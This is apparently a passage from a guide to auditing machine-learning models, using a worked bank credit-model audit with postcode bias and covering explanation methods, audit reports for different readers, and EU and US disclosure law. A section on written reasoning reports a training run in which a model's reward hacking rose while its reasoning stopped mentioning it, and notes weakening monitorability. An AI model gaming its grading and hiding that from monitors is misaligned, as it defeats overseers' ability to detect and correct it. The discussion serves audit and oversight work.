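Liu and Yang cite two articles to show that explanations can mislead. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, Rudin (2019) argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which. Rudin adds that for tables with meaningful columns, readable models are often just as accurate, so developers should use them for important decisions.

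Among the stroke models, a hospital would have gained no accuracy by choosing a neural network over a more readable model. For both outcomes, the logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine, whose effects a person can read from graphs, had areas under the ROC curve of 0.794. The gradient-boosted trees had 0.792 and the neural networks 0.791 and 0.789.

The faithfulness argument is weaker against the explanations that auditors need most. A surrogate model imitates the whole black box and will be wrong somewhere, but the statement that adding ink changed this mole's classification can be entirely true while leaving out almost everything else about the model. Rudin's advice also comes too late for an auditor whose client already uses a black box, and it is harder to follow for images, where individual pixels have no meaning. A readable model still needs an audit. The flaw that GPT-6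 Astra missed was in a logistic regression, although a doctor who could see the coefficients might have noticed that one had the wrong sign.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods can't tell a doctor whether to trust a prediction about an individual patient. A heat map may show which part of a lung a model responded to, but not what it responded to there, and the doctor is likely to assume it was something sensible. They recommend thorough testing, including on data from other hospitals, instead of requiring an explanation for each prediction.

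The user studies by Adebayo and colleagues support the objectors' doubts about what people can learn from heat maps. But auditors still have to examine what a model uses, because it can do well even at other hospitals by using a shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues warned about COVID-19 detectors. This is compatible with the objection, which is mainly to using heat maps to reassure doctors at the bedside. Oakden-Rayner, one of the objectors, later led the hip-fracture audit, which used heat maps as one of several sources of leads.

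### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read this apparent explanation without special tools. An auditor of the bank's chat assistant could search it for plans to steer customers towards the bank's own mortgage. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, consider such monitoring promising but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and that the ability to monitor may be fragile, because developers' choices can affect it.

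*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses an example Google found to argue against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting the way its work is graded.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who counted only the mentions would have reported a large improvement while the hacking was getting worse.

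In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. It was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages may not apply to others. At the end, the written reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks, so it is useful for finding faults but can't reliably show that a model has none.

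An auditor can't tell from the text of the reasoning whether training has affected it in this way, so they have to ask the developer for records of what the training rewarded and penalised, and whether either depended on the written reasoning. They can also compare the reasoning with the model's actions, such as the code it wrote or the mortgage it recommended.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than all current models on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. A high score doesn't show that a model hides anything, but it makes it less reassuring when the model's reasoning shows no sign of a problem. In its tests of new models, the UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make it possible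 to oversee models through their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

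## Reporting the results to different readers

An auditor who has confirmed a fault must then describe it to the people who can act on it. Suppose the bank's auditor finds that version 7, the model that refused the applicant in March 2026, used postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. A developer needs to know which training records to delete, while the applicant needs to know whether to pay off debt or lodge a complaint. The auditor therefore has to write separate but consistent accounts of the same finding.

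### The finding in full

Version 7 scored 10,000 applications and refused 720, all from people with high debt and a flagged postcode. When the auditor reran the 720 with an unflagged postcode and changed nothing else, every score fell from 0.9 to 0.5, below the cut-off of 0.6, so the bank would have accepted all of them.

To see whom this affected, the auditor used 2,500 applicants who had answered a voluntary question about their ethnicity.

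| | Minority applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 500 | 2,000 |
| Flagged postcode | 300 (60%) | 300 (15%) |
| High debt | 150 (30%) | 600 (30%) |
| Refused | 90 (18%) | 90 (4.5%) |

The gap in refusals is 13.5 percentage points (95% interval 10.0 to 17.0). High debt can't explain it, because it is equally common in the two groups.

The training records explain the score of 0.9. Of the 50,000 past loans, 500 combined high debt with a flagged postcode, and the records list 450 of those (90%) as defaults. The purchased batch supplied 400 of the 500 and marked every one as a default, often wrongly. Of the other 100, which were the bank's own loans, 50 ended in default, the same rate as for people with high debt elsewhere. When the developers deleted the batch and retrained the model, the score fell to 0.5.

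A hundred loans is a small sample, so the true default rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 40% to 60%. People with low debt also still score 0.3 in a flagged postcode and 0.2 elsewhere. The batch can't have caused this 10-point difference, because it contained only people with high debt. The difference exceeds the bank's 2-point limit, so the retrained model would accept the 720 applicants but still fail the audit.

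### What the audit report contains

| Part | For this audit |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 7 and the 10,000 applications it scored |
| Criteria | A change of postcode alone moves a score by at most 2 points; a named person approved the version |
| Access | Queries to the stored model, the training records, the code and the committee's minutes |
| Methods | Paired applications, refusal rates by group, a count of the training records, one retraining without the batch |
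| Findings | Postcode moves scores by 40 points at high debt (severity high) and 10 points at low debt (severity medium); the approval is on file |
| Not tested | Later versions, branch as another stand-in for ethnicity, applicants who didn't answer the ethnicity question |

The last row is necessary because readers easily assume that anything the report doesn't mention has passed. The auditor should also distinguish severity from certainty. The low-debt difference is as certain as the high-debt one, but less severe because it caused no refusals.

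The level of assurance determines how firmly the auditor can word the conclusion. ISAE 3000, the standard behind the BSI's A5 audit method, has two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, such as that the model met the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest otherwise.

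The two sentences sound alike, but the work behind them can differ greatly. Suppose a model breaks the postcode limit in 1% of paired applications. An auditor who tests 50 random pairs has a 61% chance of seeing no violation, and one who tests 299 has a 5% chance. If neither sees a violation, both can truthfully write that nothing came to their attention. ISAE 3000 doesn't prescribe a number of pairs, so readers need to find that number in the methods to judge how strong the assurance is.

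Even a thorough audit report may not cover what a reader needs to know. The BSI warns customers of AI cloud services that the existence of a report doesn't by itself show that a service suits their application. The report's usefulness depends on the intended use, its completeness, and the auditors' qualifications and independence. The BSI doesn't select the auditors or review their reports.

If the bank rented its credit model from a cloud provider, the model could receive a clean report under the BSI's AI cloud catalogue and still have the postcode fault. The catalogue covers bias only where it affects information security, because the BSI has no mandate to rule on ethical questions. An audit under the catalogue also doesn't establish whether the provider handled personal data lawfully. The provider decides how much explainability its service needs, and the report must document that need,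 the measures taken and their limits. The bank would have to read the provider's reasoning and decide whether it holds for lending.

### The finding written for five readers

The developer has to reproduce the fault and repair it, so this version keeps the numbers and identifies the data:

> Version 7 gives high-debt records a score of 0.90 in flagged postcodes and 0.50 elsewhere. Changing only the postcode should move a score by no more than 0.02. The purchased batch supplied 400 of the 500 training records that combine high debt with a flagged postcode, and all 400 were labelled "default". Retraining without that batch lowers the 0.90 score to 0.50. The low-debt scores stay at 0.30 in flagged postcodes and 0.20 elsewhere, so the retrained model still fails. The next steps are to find the source of that remaining difference and then to test branch. The test pairs and scripts are attached.

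It omits the legal background and most of the refusal rates, because neither helps anyone find the remaining difference. The manager, by contrast, has decisions to make about people and money:

> Version 7 refused 720 people whom it would have accepted at another address. It refused minority applicants four times as often as others. The main cause was a batch of loan records that we bought and didn't check. Deleting the batch would prevent these refusals but would not bring the model within our limit. We need to decide whether to reopen the 720 cases, whether to use postcode at all, and who will check purchased data.

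A manager is most likely to want the last sentence removed, because without it the problem looks solved. A short version has to keep any uncertainty that could change the decision. It can leave out the interval from 10.0 to 17.0, because the manager would make the same decision at either end.

A regulator needs to check the finding without relying on the bank's word, and may have to defend it in court:

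> Among 2,500 applicants who disclosed their ethnicity, version 7 refused 18% of minority applicants and 4.5% of others, a gap of 13.5 percentage points (95% interval 10.0 to 17.0). High debt was equally common in both groups. Changing only the postcode removed every refusal. The risk committee approved version 7, but its minutes contain no record of a postcode test. Applicants who did not disclose their ethnicity may differ from those who did. The auditor did not test later versions.

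The bank must handle the ethnicity data behind this carefully. The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows companies to process such data as an exception, when detecting or correcting bias strictly requires it. They must record why other data would not do, keep the sensitive data from other parties, and delete it afterwards. The regulator's version therefore gives totals rather than individual answers, and an outside auditor may have to send the bank a script to run instead of receiving the data. The amendment also gives bodies that enforce equality law the right to get AI Act documentation in accessible language through the market surveillance authority, so some readers of the regulator's version may be lawyers with no training in statistics.

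An American regulator would need different evidence. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with effect from 21 July. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* defines disparate impact as liability for practices that are neutral on their face but harm a protected group. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not agree with the agency's reading of the Act. While the rule stands, the gap of 13.5 points matters less to the CFPB than the committee's minutes, which could show whether anybody chose postcode because of whom it would exclude.

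The applicant has to be able to check the data, contest the refusal, and decide what to do next:

> We refused your loan on 3 March 2026 because our system rated the risk as too high. It used your debt of €24,000 and your postcode. It would have accepted you with the same debt in most other postcodes, or at your address with a debt of €20,000 or less. The rating for your area relied on loan records that we now know contained errors. A member of staff will reconsider your application without using your postcode. Please tell us if your debt or address is wrong, or if there is anything else we should consider.

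Only this version gives the applicant's own figures. It has no intervals, because there is no sampling error in how version 7 treated one application. A bank's lawyers might prefer to mention only the debt, but the applicant might then spend a year paying off €4,000 without learning that they had grounds for a complaint.

Members of the public want to know whether the fault could have affected them and whether the bank has dealt with it:

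> A fault in our credit model led us to refuse 720 people in 2026 because of where they lived. It affected people from ethnic minorities about four times as often as others. We are contacting everyone concerned and will reconsider their applications. The audit covered one version of the model. Nobody has yet audited the version we use now.

### How people read explanations

The applicant's version relies on the reader drawing the right conclusion from two counterfactuals, and experiments suggest that even specialists may misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools on data with common faults, and surveyed 197 more. The participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

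Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied lay people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Their 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that had two or eight inputs and either visible or hidden weights. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at predicting its output. But seeing the weights didn't make people follow the model more when that would have helped them, and it made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. A bank that gives applicants an accurate list of its model's weights could therefore make them less likely to notice a large mistake.

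Both studies predate current models, but later work has similar findings. In the 2022 study, for example, heat maps didn't help people who had not been told about possible shortcuts. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites tests in which people were unsure how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with.

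Counterfactuals are easier to understand, but *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that readers may assume more than counterfactuals guarantee. A loan applicant may take two years to act on a counterfactual and will assume that it still holds, but with a complex model it may not, because she is now two years older. She may also assume that improving further in the same direction can't hurt, but it can if the model's risk score rises again at very low debt, perhaps because few people with almost no debt appear in its training data. The paper proposes adding an explanation card that addresses such assumptions. The letter to the bank's applicant is also limited to what version 7 would have done, and the next version may behave differently.

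One remedy is to give a range instead of a single point, as the letter does with "€20,000 or less". *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) examines how users benefit from counterfactuals of this kind. Researchers should measure understanding and trust separately, because the data scientists Kaur and colleagues studied had plenty of trust despite understanding too little.

Every version for a lay reader also has to leave out some detail, since no patient would read a 128-term formula for a stroke model, or even the analyst's 42-term one. But the way a writer shortens an explanation can mislead the reader. In the Shapley summary of the refused loan, debt added 0.45 to a starting score of 0.2 and postcode added 0.25, for a total of 0.9. An applicant could reasonably subtract 0.25 from 0.9, get 0.65, and conclude that the bank would have refused them at any address. In fact, the model's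 score at another address is 0.5, and the bank would have accepted them.

The shares mislead because they reduce the whole difference between two applicants to two numbers. A writer can instead make a narrower, exact claim, such as "The bank would have accepted you if you had lived at another address." This omits nearly everything about the model, but it is true and the applicant can use it. A narrow claim can still mislead by omission, so someone who has seen the full report should check each short version against it.

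### What a refused applicant is owed in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already covers the March 2026 refusal. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but for years courts disagreed about what that meant. Górski describes rulings in Amsterdam and Austria that required disclosing only general weights across all cases. Under those rulings, the applicant would have learned that a flagged postcode raises scores by 0.19 on average in the bank's population, but not that postcode had added 0.4 in their own case.

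The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave a fuller answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was good. It claimed that disclosing more would reveal a trade secret.

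An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that a woman whose credit had been scored should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. To let her check these, the company should also supply a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard. For a credit profile, a court could find it enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result, in effect a counterfactual explanation.

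A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), national law can't have a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An auditor's full report can therefore support a short letter to the applicant, because the authority can read the full report.

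The judgment doesn't settle whether the bank may choose the more convenient of two counterfactuals. A letter about debt alone would satisfy the suggestion about different data, but it would hardly describe the principles actually applied. The right can also work slowly. More than five years after an Austrian court ruled for the customer in October 2019, judges were still deciding what the company had to tell her.

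This GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might argue that the right doesn't apply because an officer made the final decision. Górski notes that the Court read this condition broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, applying it to a credit agency's score if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bank's argument looks weak if the log shows that the officer confirmed the refusal after four seconds.

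The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold, because the creditworthiness assessment only has to involve automated processing of personal data. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026, too late to cover the March refusal. Article 18 entitles the consumer to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. It also requires lenders to base assessments on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A bank that uses postcodes would have to explain which of these categories they fall under.

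Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, even if another company built the system.

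It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general date of application is still 2 August 2026, and the amendment doesn't postpone Article 86. But it postpones the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, so a company could argue that there are no high-risk systems for the right to cover until then. Systems already in use by that date come under the Act's rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for public authorities. Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive, rather than Article 86, governs credit scoring. Article 86 may therefore matter more to someone rejected by a hiring tool than to someone refused credit.

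Other countries require less disclosure. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's data protection act entitles people to a summary of their data and how it is processed, but not to any information about a decision.

### Notices of refused credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, American lenders that refuse credit must state the specific principal reasons, in practice usually no more than four, whether or not they used a model. Writing that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. A list of the key factors that lowered a credit score isn't enough either, as the CFPB pointed out, quoting the official commentary. If postcode was a main reason for the refusal, the notice would have to name it.

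The CFPB had applied the duty to give specific reasons to complex algorithms in two circulars, 2022-03 and 2023-03. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawals removed the agency's advice, but the duty remains in force because it comes from the statute and the regulation. An industry column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), reports a new circular from May 2026 with much the same message. A lender shouldn't rely on a column as its source for the new circular, but it has to give specific reasons whether or not the report is accurate.

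These notices are short and concrete, which suits a lay reader. But they list reasons without showing how much would have to change, so an applicant who reads "high debt" doesn't learn that €20,000 was the limit. The lender writes the list, and only someone who can query the model can tell whether those reasons decided the case.

### Justification instead of explanation

Górski argues that the law should require justifications for decisions instead of technical explanations. Technical explanations grew out of developers' needs, and passing them on to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction" in which the company complies but the customer learns nothing useful. A refused borrower needs a justification that gives the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and the argument from these to the decision.

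The argument rests on a distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge gives the parties reasons they can examine and appeal against, but isn't expected to describe the mental processes behind the ruling. A judge may also rely on an expert, but can't justify a ruling merely by citing the expert's opinion. Górski thinks a bank, likewise, may rely on a credit score but shouldn't justify a decision merely by citing the score. He points to European guidelines under which a company should explain which categories of data it used, why they are relevant, how it built the profile, and how the profile was used in the decision.

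The postcode finding supports part of this. An applicant cannot argue with a Shapley share of 0.25, but can question why a postcode counts as a financial circumstance. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment also supports Górski's view that a formula is not an explanation.

A good justification can have nothing to do with the decision. The bank could write that a debt of €24,000 exceeds its limit for prudent lending, cite the contract terms and the duty to assess creditworthiness, and never mention postcode. All of this could be true, but the bank accepted people with the same debt at other addresses, so the stated reason did not decide the case on its own. A judge's published reasons constrain the judge to some extent, because a higher court can compare them with the law and with similar cases, but the model will go on using postcode whatever the bank writes in its letter.

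Someone therefore has to test whether the stated reasons match the model's behaviour, using the technical methods that Górski wants to keep away from consumers. He doesn't reject these methods altogether, and gives the example of an explanation that reveals age discrimination and so provides an argument for court. He also suggests that language models could write the justifications, but concedes that the results may only seem convincing, and proposes adding logical rules written by experts. Those rules would help with consistency, but they would describe how people think the credit model works, and an audit is supposed to check whether it does work that way.

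His evidence about readers comes largely from lawyers and concerns methods such as LIME and SHAP, so it has little bearing on a plain counterfactual. The applicant's letter above combines the two approaches. It states what would have changed the decision, which an auditor can verify by querying the model, and acknowledges that the bank had no good reason for its rating of the area.

### What public summaries leave out

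New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish a summary of their yearly bias audit. It gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity. It also gives impact ratios, each of which divides a group's rate by that of the most favoured group:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group / highest selection rate of any group

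If the bank published such a summary, it would compare acceptance rates. Version 7 accepted 82% of minority applicants and 95.5% of others, so the ratio is 0.82 / 0.955 = 0.86. American employment agencies have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb for when a gap deserves attention, and the bank's ratio is above that. But the model refused 18% of minority applicants and 4.5% of others, a fourfold difference. When most applicants are accepted, the ratio of acceptance rates can be close to 1 even if refusal rates differ greatly, so a summary should compare both acceptances and refusals.

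The New York summary also doesn't have to explain a gap. A reader would see 0.86 without learning about the postcodes or the purchased records, and couldn't tell whether the gap came from a fault in the model or from real differences in debt. The city sets no minimum ratio, so the summary doesn't show whether the tool passed or failed. It doesn't have to give a margin of error, although ratios for small groups are unreliable. Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the summary doesn't have to cover age or disability. In some circumstances, the figures may come from other employers that use the same tool, whose applicants may be quite different.

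Companies can legitimately leave some things out of a public summary, such as personal data and details that would help applicants cheat. The bank could still publish its criteria, the number of people refused, the version audited, the cause of the fault, and what the auditor did not test.
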